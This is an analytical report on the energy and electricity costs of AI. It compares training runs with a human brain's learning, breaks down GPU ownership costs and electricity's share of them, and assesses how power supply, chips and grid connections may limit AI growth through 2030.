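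That is a reasonable explanation of why models need so much training. The genome's small size doesn't refute it, because a few good rules about how to learn could greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. But the explanation gives no reason to add the ancestors' food to the human total. Even if pre-training does some of what evolution did for people, the model also benefits from human writing.

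The ancestors Altman includes in the energy needed to train a person "learned not to get eaten by predators" and also worked out science. Natural selection may have favoured people who avoided predators, but each generation learns science through teaching and writing, and language models learn from the same writing. If the energy used by the ancestors who discovered calculus counts towards a person's training, it should also count towards the training of a model that learned from calculus textbooks.

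The model's share could be large. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5 trillion words, and the people who wrote them produced 300 words an hour, the speed assumed for the human writer in the previous section. The writing took about 17 billion hours, and the writers' bodies used 1,700 GWh in that time, more than five times the energy of training Grok 4. Adding a share of each writer's upbringing brings the total to almost 6,000 GWh. Counting all of that energy toward the model would also be unfair, since the writers were writing for other readers. The simplest fair rule is to leave out the energy earlier generations used, for both the person and the model.

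### A child hears far fewer words

Not counting evolution, a large training run uses thousands of times more energy than raising a person, mainly because models train on much more data. Amodei told Patel that models train on trillions of tokens, whereas people don't see trillions of words.

A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 146 million in 20 years, or 290 million tokens at two tokens per word. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 34,000 times as large. Even someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear only 1.4 billion words by the age of 20.

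Data efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example, is separate from operations per joule. The two combine in a simple estimate of a training run's energy:

energy = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ operations per joule.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model takes two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

The table applies this to a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on H100s at the data-centre efficiency of 0.23 trillion operations per joule. For the brain and body, it divides 20 years of energy use by the number of tokens heard.

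| Learner | Tokens | Joules per token | Total, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 years | 290 million | 43 | 3.5 |
| Whole body, 20 years | 290 million | 220 | 17.5 |
| Model on H100s | 10 trillion | 2.6 | 7,200 |
| Same model, chips 207 times as efficient | 10 trillion | 0.013 | 35 |
| Same model, given only a child's number of tokens | 290 million | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The model uses about a sixteenth of the brain's energy per token, but it needs so many tokens that its total energy use is about 2,000 times the brain's. On chips at the estimated limit of conventional technology, 207 times as efficient as the H100, the model would still use ten times as much energy as the brain. Nobody knows how to train a model to learn as much from a child's 290 million tokens, but doing so on today's chips would take 0.2 MWh, which a brain uses in about 14 months.

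Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life takes as much energy, about 22 MWh, as training a model with 10 billion parameters. This comparison also depends on the amount of training data. It is about right if the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, since the formula gives roughly 14 MWh. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 720 MWh.

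Counting only words understates what a child takes in. If each of the million or so nerve fibres from one eye carried ten one-bit signals a second, that eye would deliver more than 500 terabytes over 20 years of waking life, while 10 trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes. But much of what the eye sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk, so vision probably doesn't explain most of why children can learn language from far fewer words than models do.

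The model also learns a wider range of skills than any 20-year-old has, including writing in dozens of languages and answering questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history. Some of the extra data is needed for this breadth, so the 34,000-fold gap overstates how much worse the model is at learning any one thing.

### What would narrow the gap

Better learning algorithms would help most, but only if they reduce total computation. A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text ten times, which gets more out of each page but uses as much energy as training once on ten times as much new text. A bigger model may also learn more from each token while using more energy to process it.

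The brain seems to change only the connections involved in an experience, while standard training adjusts all the parameters a model uses, over all the available data. Olin-Ammentorp notes that researchers have tried many alternatives, but none yet trains a large language model well by selectively updating its parameters.

Models can already learn from small amounts of material without changing their parameters, by reading it as part of a request. Amodei told Patel that models are very good at this, even with a million tokens. By the earlier estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 120 to 240 Wh to read that much, plus the energy of comparing each token with the earlier ones. A person would need about 42 hours to listen to the same material (500,000 words), and the brain would use over 800 Wh in that time. But the person may remember some of it for years, while the model needs the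 text, or stored notes on it, each time it uses the material.

Patel was not fully persuaded, and asked why companies build special training exercises to teach models to use particular office programs if models learn so well from what they read. He attributed to the computer scientist Rich Sutton the related objection that a system with a human-like ability to learn wouldn't need such exercises. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to teach every skill separately. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly on other kinds of writing, and began to generalise only when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects practice on a wide range of tasks to have the same effect, and guesses that the difference in data efficiency won't matter in the end.

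Developers can also avoid some of the cost by training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax also spent a larger share of its R&D budget on final training runs than OpenAI did. One would expect this of a company that could skip some experiments, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Students similarly save effort when they learn physics from a textbook instead of repeating three centuries of experiments.

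## How much of the cost of AI computing is electricity?

Electricity usually makes up about a tenth of the cost of AI computing, or less. Training Grok 4 took about 310 GWh, which would cost roughly $30 million at 9.64 cents per kWh, the average price for US industrial customers in August 2026 (US Energy Information Administration, *Electricity Monthly Update*, 2026). The run also took an estimated 246 million hours of H100 time. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.42 an hour. At that rate, the run would cost about $350 million, most of it for the chips and the machines around them.

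### One hour on one accelerator

Nvidia's GB300, from the generation before Rubin, has well-documented costs. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor's analysis of recent purchase orders, puts a rack of 72 GPUs at just under $5 million. Installing and connecting it brings the total to about $5.7 million, or $79,000 per GPU.

The yearly cost of a machine that lasts five years is more than a fifth of its price, because the money tied up in it could have earned a return elsewhere. In its model of a large data centre, Epoch AI charges 24% of the price of servers and networks each year, which is equivalent to a five-year life and a return of 6.4% a year. The GPU's share of the installed rack therefore costs

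$79,000 × 0.24 ÷ 8,760 hours = $2.16 an hour.

*Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the broker Groww, puts the 2026 cost of a building with its power and cooling equipment at about $11.3 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Each GPU's share of the rack draws about 1.9 kW, so its share of the building costs $22,000. Buildings last longer than computing equipment, and Epoch AI counts 13% of their cost each year, which comes to 33 cents an hour per GPU. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* allows 21 cents an hour for technicians to look after an eight-GPU server, or about 3 cents per GPU.

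SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts power use at 2.12 kW per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. At 9.64 cents per kWh, electricity costs about 20 cents an hour per GPU.

| Part | Cost per GPU-hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $1.29 | 47.6% |
| Rest of the rack | $0.61 | 22.4% |
| Network connection and installation | $0.26 | 9.5% |
| Building, with power and cooling equipment | $0.33 | 12.0% |
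| Technicians | $0.03 | 1.0% |
| Electricity | $0.20 | 7.5% |
| Total | $2.72 | 100% |

The total leaves out storage and the main switches that link racks. It is still higher than SemiAnalysis' figure of $2.31 an hour for the largest buyers, probably because Data Gravity's prices come from small orders. At $2.31, electricity would be 9% of the cost. For a customer who rents the GPU at the retail price of $5.00 an hour, electricity is 4% of the price.

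The table also assumes that the GPU always draws full power. Epoch AI's model uses an average load of 71% of the maximum. At that load, electricity would cost 15 cents an hour and make up 5.5% of the cost.

### What changes the share

If P is the power in kilowatts, e the price per kilowatt-hour and C all the other costs per hour, then

electricity's share = P × e ÷ (C + P × e).

For the GB300, P is 2.12 and C is $2.51. The table below varies the inputs and holds the return at 6.4% when the service life of the rack and network changes.

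| Change | Total cost per GPU-hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.72 | 7.5% |
| Electricity at 5 cents per kWh | $2.62 | 4.0% |
| Electricity at 15 cents | $2.83 | 11.2% |
| Electricity at twice the August 2026 price | $2.92 | 14.0% |
| Three-year service life | $3.95 | 5.2% |
| Seven-year service life | $2.19 | 9.3% |
| GPU at half the price | $2.07 | 9.9% |
| GPU free | $1.42 | 14.4% |
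| Half-price GPU, seven-year life and electricity at 15 cents | $1.82 | 17.5% |

Even if Nvidia's GPUs were free, electricity would be only about a seventh of the cost of AI computing, because the rest of the rack, the network and the building are expensive too.

Other chips follow the same pattern. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists hourly ownership costs of $1.17 for an H100, $1.03 for Google's Ironwood and $3.61 for Rubin. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw up to about 1.7 kW, so electricity makes up 14% of the cost. Ironwood draws about 1.2 kW with cooling, which puts electricity's share at 12%. For Rubin the share is 7%, using Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW for each GPU and its supporting equipment.

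Idle time affects the cost of AI computing more than the price of electricity does. By Data Gravity's figures, a GB300 costs $2.56 per hour of use if customers use it 90% of the time, and $3.84 if they use it 60% of the time. The $1.28 difference is six times the GPU's total electricity cost.

### Published estimates for training and serving

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 of the largest models released up to the end of 2023. It counts the value that hardware lost during each training run as the hardware cost, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. On average, electricity made up 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. For four models, including GPT-4, the paper also estimates the cost of experiments and researchers' pay. With these included, staff pay,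 including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity only 2% to 6%.

Patel and Nishball estimate that training Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta, on H100s costs $1.95 and uses 8.8 million joules (2.4 kWh) per million tokens. At the industrial electricity price of August 2025, that energy costs 22 cents, or 11% of the total.

Epoch AI's 2026 model covers a whole data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which costs $8.5 billion a year. Cooling and electrical losses add 14% to the power, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, so the yearly bill is

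1 million kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $590 million.

Electricity makes up 7% of the total yearly cost. If the servers last three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If they last seven years, the cost is $7 billion and the share is 8.4%.

CloudRift's figures suggest that electricity is a higher share of the cost for small operators. For a server with eight B200s, the listed costs total about $21.40 an hour, including $2.49 (12%) for electricity.

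A Morgan Stanley model reported by Wccftech seems to imply the highest share for electricity. It gives a total cost of $807 million for a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Suppose that is a yearly figure and these systems are the most expensive option, at $2.27 billion spread over four years. Subtracting them and the building then leaves about $170 million, or 21% of the total, for operating costs. If all of that went on 100 megawatts of electricity, the price would be nearly 20 cents per kWh. The bank used an average of global electricity prices, while the other estimates use US industrial prices or similar ones.

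| Estimate | Electricity's share | Costs included |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, final training run | 9% | Servers, network and electricity |
| Cottier and colleagues, full development | 2–6% | The same, plus experiments and researchers |
| Patel and Nishball, Llama 3 405B | 11% | Servers, network, storage and running costs for one successful run |
| Epoch AI, one-gigawatt data centre | 7% | Servers, network, building, substations, land, staff, maintenance, water and taxes |
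| CloudRift, eight B200s | 12% | Server, financing, spares, rented space, network and technicians |
| Morgan Stanley, GB200 data centre | Up to 21% | Chips, building and operating costs |

Training and serving models use similar chips, so electricity is a similar share of the hourly cost of each. Electricity is a much smaller share of what customers pay. If Hausfather's coding agent used about 60 Wh per million tokens, the electricity for a million tokens cost about 0.6 cents, which would be 0.6% of the price if a customer paid $1 for them.

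### Power costs hidden in the building

Electricity is a small share of the cost, but supplying power is still expensive. Most of the money spent on a data-centre building goes into the equipment that brings in electricity, distributes it, backs it up and removes the heat. In the GB300 example, the building and electricity together cost 53 cents an hour, about a fifth of the total. Data Gravity puts the facility's share of five-year costs at a similar 18% to 26% when the rack's owner rents space at market rates.

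A company that builds its own power station moves even more of the cost out of the electricity line of its accounts. It pays for the turbines as part of the site and then buys fuel, so it may record very little purchased electricity. Epoch AI assumes that its model data centre takes all its power from the grid, and says that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive. According to HEC Paris, estimates of the cost of building an efficient type of gas plant are 65% higher than projections made before 2022.

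### Why buyers still want efficient chips

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a GB300-hour by only 7.5%. Facilities Dive (2026) reported that the average price paid by all electricity customers in Virginia, which has many data centres, rose 26.3% in the year to February 2026. The same rise would add about 5 cents, or 2%, to the cost of a GB300-hour. Ostrovsky mentions a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. If a data centre's whole electricity bill rose that much, its computing would cost under 6% more.

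Buyers therefore have little reason to pay for efficiency just to lower their electricity bills. A chip that did the GB300's work on half the power would save about 10 cents an hour, or $4,500 over five years, which is 6% of the $79,000 that each installed GPU costs.

Efficiency is worth far more when a site cannot get more power. Suppose an operator has 100 megawatts, enough for about 47,000 GB300s, and could rent out any number of GPUs at $5.00 an hour each. Each GPU costs $2.31 an hour to own and run, leaving a profit of $2.69. If a new chip did the same work for the same price on half the power, the operator could install twice as many.

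| Situation | Yearly value of halving the power per chip |
|---|---|
| Operator keeps the same number of chips and pays for less electricity | $42 million |
| Operator fills the site with twice as many chips | $1.1 billion |

The second figure assumes that demand is strong enough to keep the price at $5.00 and every chip in use, but the gap is so large that much weaker assumptions would lead to the same conclusion. With GB300s, the operator would break even if it paid nearly $1.40 for each extra kilowatt-hour, about 14 times the usual price.

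Nvidia argues in *What is the most energy-efficient accelerator for inference* (2026), a page advertising its chips, that more tokens per watt bring in more revenue from the same power supply. The page assumes that electricity is the main cost of running AI models, which doesn't fit the estimates above, but the argument about revenue holds without that assumption.

In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) use early test results from the cloud company CoreWeave to compare Rubin with older chips on tokens per megawatt and tokens per dollar. Rubin costs $3.57 per GPU-hour, about 50% more than the GB300 at $2.36. It produces nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second. The gains per dollar are a little smaller because Rubin costs more. An operator with plenty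 of power should care mostly about the cost per token, while one with a fixed supply also has to consider how many tokens the site can produce.

### Ten thousand brains for a 20-dollar wage

Energy is an even smaller part of the cost of human work. A person's body uses about 0.1 kWh an hour. If food costs $10 a day, an hour's energy costs 42 cents, about 2% of a $20 hourly wage. Food costs over 40 times as much as electricity per kilowatt-hour, but employers pay for a worker's time and skill rather than energy.

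A machine can therefore be far less efficient than a brain and still be cheaper to use. For an hourly wage w and an electricity price e, the electricity for an hour's worth of work costs as much as the wage when the machine uses

w ÷ (0.02 × e)

times as much energy as a brain, because a 20-watt brain uses 0.02 kWh an hour. With a $20 wage and electricity at 9.64 cents, the answer is about 10,000. The wage would buy 207 kWh, enough to run 10,000 brains for an hour.

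Including the cost of hardware lowers this limit considerably. At $2.72 per GPU-hour, $20 pays for 7.4 hours on a GB300, which uses about 15.6 kWh in that time. The machine could then use about 780 times as much energy as the brain before it cost as much as the worker.

| Hourly wage | Break-even energy use, electricity only | Break-even energy use, all computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2,600 brains | 195 brains |
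| $20 | 10,400 brains | 780 brains |
| $100 | 52,000 brains | 3,900 brains |

Today's AI systems are usually far from these limits. Bahi gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent. That much electricity costs 1.4 cents, while all the computing for the task costs about 19 cents if it runs on GB300s at the cost worked out above. Even the agent that had a server to itself used only 8 cents' worth of electricity (830 Wh) per attempt.

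Checking the agent's work can cost more than running it. Five minutes of a $20-an-hour worker's time costs $1.67, more than 100 times the cost of the electricity for the delegated task. An employer choosing between a person and an agent should therefore care much more about how often the agent succeeds than how much energy it uses.

### What would make electricity matter more

Electricity's share would rise most if competition brought chip prices close to the cost of making them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that manufacturing a cluster of H100s, with its servers and networking, cost about $8,700 per GPU. Patel and Nishball put the price of such equipment, with storage, at about $31,000 per GPU in 2025. If buyers paid only the manufacturing cost, an H100-hour would cost about 67 cents, calculated as for the GB300, and electricity would make up about a quarter of that.

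Keeping chips in service longer would also raise electricity's share of the cost. Once an operator has paid for a chip and the building, the remaining costs are mostly electricity. A paid-off H100 costs about 16 cents an hour in electricity and 3 cents for technicians, so on a site with spare power it is worth running for any customer who pays more than about 20 cents an hour.

On a site without spare power, the same H100 uses electricity that could run a newer chip. Its 1.7 kW would run four-fifths of a GB300, which at the retail price would bring in about $2.16 an hour after costs. A power shortage can therefore lead operators to retire chips early. This raises the yearly cost of hardware and keeps electricity's share of the total low, even though each extra kilowatt is worth more.

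## Does energy limit how fast AI can advance?

The amount of power companies can get, and how soon, limits AI more than the price of electricity does. Electricity is usually a tenth or less of the cost of AI computing, so few companies would cancel a project because the price doubled. Waiting for power costs them much more. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $8.5 billion a year, doubling the electricity price adds about $0.6 billion. If the chips and building are ready but the grid connection comes a year late, the owner bears most of the other $7.9 billion with no computing to sell.

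### From gigawatts to computing

The amount of computing a site can do depends on two numbers:

operations per second = power in watts × achieved operations per joule.

Sharma uses this identity to estimate how much machine computing the world's energy could support, assuming 10^12 operations per joule, about what the newest chips achieve with 8-bit numbers. At that efficiency, a one-gigawatt site does 10^21 operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it does

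10^9 watts × 10^12 operations per joule × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOPs.

That is about 17 times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. With H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, the same site would perform only about 2 × 10^27 operations.

A gigawatt could run 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the one-gigawatt site supports a million brain equivalents at 1 kilowatt each. Carlsmith's full range runs from 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives 100 million brain equivalents, to 10^17, which gives 10,000. Sharma assumes 10^16, which gives 100,000.

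Sharma argues that the world's energy supply doesn't limit machine computing. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts in all forms, enough for 20 billion brain equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and data centres used only about 0.24% of it in 2024. This is physically correct, but most of that energy is fuel for engines, furnaces and boilers, while an AI company needs electricity at a particular site in a particular year.

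### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Use by data centres built for AI rose by 50%. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that these AI data centres used 155 TWh, an average of about 18 gigawatts and roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity. Their use has grown since, and Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide.

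In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, twice the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). It is slightly higher than the 950 TWh the agency projected earlier in the year.

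The growth in data centres' electricity use is small compared with the world's total consumption. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts that total at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and reports an IEA forecast that it will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year. According to Ritchie, data centres account for about 9% of the expected growth in demand worldwide, but as much as half of the expected growth in the United States. They already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, so local grids can run short even when global supply is ample.

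### Waiting for the grid

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build everything they propose, so these queues overstate future demand, but they still delay the serious projects.

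Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls. Nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply.

On-site gas may not be a quick source of power for everyone. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose 70% in 2025. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre power by 2030, but only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

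Data centres could also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when it is busiest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if US data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts of demand. That cut is equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. But a training run is hard to pause, and owners lose money whenever their chips are idle.

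Ostrovsky concludes that US power supply will "probably" keep up with demand. US generation has barely grown for decades, but demand has barely grown either, so the lack of growth is weak evidence that the country can't build more. Companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. The previous section's figures support this, since an operator with customers waiting could pay about 14 times the usual electricity price for extra power and still break even. But turbines, transformers and permits take time to get, even for companies willing to pay more, so Ostrovsky's argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2027.

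### Power for the largest training runs

The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Ostrovsky expects that if this continues, the largest runs will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 gigawatts the largest US power plant can generate. A company could still spread such a run over several data centres that have their own power supplies and are linked by optical fibre.

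If chip efficiency rises by 40% a year, a 100-day training run using 10 gigawatts in 2030 would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOPs, over 600 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

Sharma projects that training computation will grow 3.5-fold a year from 2026 to 2035, or about 80,000-fold in total. If efficiency rose 40% a year, it would improve 21-fold over that period, so the energy per run would have to grow about 3,900-fold. Sharma estimates that a leading run in 2026 uses 83 gigawatt-hours, so one in 2035 would use about 325 terawatt-hours. Over 100 days, that run would draw an average of 135 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to average in 2030. Training computation will therefore have to grow more slowly than Sharma projects, or chips will have to improve much faster than they have so far.

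### Chips, memory and money

A data center with enough power can still be empty if chips are scarce. A gigawatt supplies about 470,000 GB300s, which cost around $37 billion to buy and install. Making each GPU involves joining processors to stacks of fast memory, a delicate step called packaging, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can limit supply.

Several of these shortages exist at once. The IEA reports that bottlenecks in advanced chip manufacturing have worsened and that a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Money could run short too. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas, and companies can no longer pay for data-centre construction entirely from their own funds. If investors lost confidence in AI, construction would slow even where power was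 available.

The most useful improvement depends on which resource is scarcest. When power is scarce, a chip that does twice as many operations per joule doubles the computing a site can do. When chips are scarce, the same improvement saves electricity but adds no computing unless each chip also becomes faster. Builders order chips and grid connections years ahead so that they arrive together, and a delay in either keeps both from being used.

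These bottlenecks are also why the IEA's high and low scenarios for 2030 are within only about 100 TWh of its central one. Ritchie explains that much of the supply is already settled, because data centres take several years to build and the equipment for them is scarce. The scenarios diverge only after 2030.

### When a billion people use agents

Bahi argues that electricity already limits how fast companies can deploy AI, and gives a rule for estimating demand. A person whose AI use takes 24 Wh of electricity a day uses an average of 1 watt, so a billion such people would use 1 gigawatt.

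| One person's daily use | Wh per day | Average power for a billion people, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers and 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.9 |
| 30 short answers, 10 reasoning answers and 5 long documents | 72 | 3 |
| 20 short answers, 20 images and 2 short videos | 279 | 12 |
| 20 short answers and 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 |

Ordinary chat accounts for little of AI's electricity use. Even ten billion text queries a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI data centres used in 2025. Ritchie calls the other 98% a puzzle, because companies don't say what they use it for. Training, video and AI features built into search engines, advertising and office software probably account for much of it.

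AI agents could greatly increase demand for power. If a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day, the agents would use about as much power as all the world's data centres in 2026. That is 63 watts per person, about three times what a human brain uses. The estimate is based on one heavy user's logs and assumes that agents become no more efficient, so it describes a possible outcome and is not a forecast.

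### The electricity for a working day

A model published in 2026 estimates how much electricity AI would use if it did a large share of all human work. AI companies don't publish their energy use per token, so the model's author, an engineer with a background in energy, infers it from prices. The model draws each input from a range of values. The table uses the central values to show the calculation for the equivalent of one eight-hour working day.

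| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the tokens | 12 million tokens × $1.40 per million | $16.80 |
| Cost of producing them | 60% of the price | $10.08 |
| Cost of electricity | 12% of the cost of producing them | $1.21 |
| Electricity used | $1.21 ÷ $0.06 per kWh | 20 kWh |

AI doing the work of a billion people, 250 days a year, would use about 5,000 TWh of electricity a year. Replacing the whole global workforce would take about 20,000 TWh a year, or 70% of the electricity the world used in 2025.

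The first version of the analysis assumed about 140 million tokens per working day at $5 per million. A reader then pointed to published figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, whose AI agents did eight hours' worth of its analysts' work for roughly $7 to $30 in tokens, at about $1 per million. The revised version lowers the central estimates to roughly 10 million tokens per working day and $1 per million, which together cut the electricity estimate about 70-fold. It concentrates on AI doing 50% of the world's work, whereas the first version had raised concerns at just 3%.

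The author still thinks that having agents do half of all human work by 2030 would strain the energy supply, and suggests that they would have to average around 10 million tokens per working day for this to be possible. The model's own results imply a stricter limit of between 5 and 6 million tokens, because the model gives 11,000 TWh at 15 million tokens and the author allows for only 4,000 TWh of new supply by 2030.

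Token counts could also rise as agents take on longer jobs. Because an agent rereads its history at every step, a job with twice as many steps takes about four times as many tokens. Agents can use fewer tokens by summarising their history, but they may lose something they need later.

The model may greatly overstate the energy per token. Its central values imply about 1,700 Wh per million tokens, while Hausfather's estimate for his own coding agent works out to about 60. At 60 Wh, a billion workers' worth of AI would use 180 TWh instead of 5,000. Either AI companies charge far more for tokens than it costs to produce them, or Hausfather's estimate is too low, and only the companies have the data to determine which.

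### Why efficiency hasn't reduced total use

AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy per AI task fell tenfold that year, in line with the IEA's estimate, they did roughly 15 times as much work. AI companies reported about three times as many users, so the work per user would have grown about fivefold. Much of the increase probably came from reasoning models and agents.

Ostrovsky explains that developers use efficiency gains to build larger models, which can do more and so attract more customers. This is the rebound effect. But people also use AI more because it has become better, and some would have done so even if the energy per task had stayed the same.

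A shortage of power makes the rebound effect stronger, because an operator with customers waiting uses more efficient chips to sell more tokens with the same amount of electricity. More efficient chips would reduce electricity use only if customers no longer wanted the extra tokens.

Better algorithms loosen the energy limit because they reduce the number of operations each task needs:

tasks per second = power × operations per joule ÷ operations per task.

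Google cut its energy use per prompt 33-fold, and attributed a factor of 23 to better models. Chips whose energy efficiency improves by 40% a year would take more than nine years to achieve that 23-fold saving. A company can also install a better model on chips it already owns, without waiting for a turbine or a new grid connection.

Energy savings are most certain for tasks AI can already do. Reaching a new level of ability has usually taken more computation, and finding better algorithms requires many experiments that also use energy.

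### Robots and phones

Brain-like efficiency would matter most in machines that run on batteries, such as phones and robots. A typical phone battery holds about 15 Wh, so even hardware that matched the brain's 20 watts would drain it in 45 minutes. Heat is a tighter limit, because a phone that gives off more than a few watts for long becomes uncomfortable to hold.

A phone also has only one user, so it can't spread the energy used to fetch parameters across many people. Suppose its memory uses as much energy per bit as an H100's. A model with 3 billion 4-bit parameters, generating 20 tokens a second, would then use 2.8 watts to fetch them and drain the battery in about five hours. At the same speed, a model with 100 billion parameters would use 93 watts and drain it in ten minutes, and its 50 gigabytes might not fit in the phone. Phones therefore run small models and send harder requests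 to data centres.

Robots can't always do that. A robot that is losing its balance has to react within a fraction of a second, even if its wireless connection fails. The table shows a humanoid robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, assuming that its motors draw 300 watts and that batteries store 250 watt-hours per kilogram.

| Power for computing | Battery life | Battery needed for eight hours of computing |
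|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 6.3 hours | 0.6 kg |
| 200 W | 4 hours | 6.4 kg |
| 1,000 W | 1.5 hours | 32 kg |

Cutting the power used by a robot's computer from 1,000 watts to 200 more than doubles the battery life. Cutting it from 200 to 20 adds a little over two hours, and further savings hardly matter because by then the motors use nearly all the energy. A robot's computer therefore doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to be practical. Designers can also keep balance and reflexes on board and leave slower planning to a data centre, which can serve many robots at once.

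### The next two years

Power shortages will probably delay many data centres by months, and a few by years, through 2028. Memory and advanced chips look about as scarce as power until at least the end of 2027, so more electricity alone wouldn't speed up AI much.

A power shortage is least likely to hold back the largest training runs. A one-gigawatt run would use a small share of the tens of gigawatts that AI already draws, and the first phase of a Meta site due in early 2028 will have 1.7 gigawatts alone. A company short of power can also take computing away from its customers to train its next model. A shortage would therefore first raise prices, tighten usage limits and slow the spread of AI agents. Research could still slow down, because companies use much of their computing for experiments.

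### To 2030

Energy is more likely to slow AI's growth noticeably between 2028 and 2030. The table compares three paths for AI's electricity use from 2025, assuming that chip efficiency rises by 40% a year. The middle path uses Ostrovsky's figure of 100 gigawatts for US data centres in 2030, and assumes another 50 gigawatts elsewhere and an average load of 71%.

| Path | AI's electricity use in 2030, TWh | Growth in power | Growth in computing |
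|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, tripling by 2030 | 465 | 3 times | 16 times |
| 100 GW in the US and 50 GW elsewhere | 930 | 6 times | 32 times |
| Doubling every year | 5,000 | 32 times | 170 times |

Annual doubling can't last that long. By 2030 it would take nearly all the growth in electricity that the IEA expects for the whole world, leaving almost none for cars, factories or air conditioning. On the IEA's path, AI computing would have a little over two years' less growth by 2030 than with annual doubling. But it would still grow by about 75% a year, and better algorithms would get more out of each operation.

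### If AI did most human work

Energy could become a main constraint on replacing the whole workforce with AI agents, but only if the agents use as much energy as the price-based model suggests. At 20 kWh per working day, full replacement would require 18 years of the world's expected growth in electricity supply.

The number of chips needed would also be a problem. Using 20,000 TWh a year would take about a billion GB300s, costing around $85 trillion. Even with enough electricity, nobody could replace the workforce at that level of efficiency. AI would first have to do the same work with far less hardware, which would normally mean using far less energy too.

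At Hausfather's 60 Wh per million tokens, the same work would take about 720 TWh a year, less than the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Energy would then affect how quickly AI took over human work and where companies built the data centres, but it wouldn't prevent the change.
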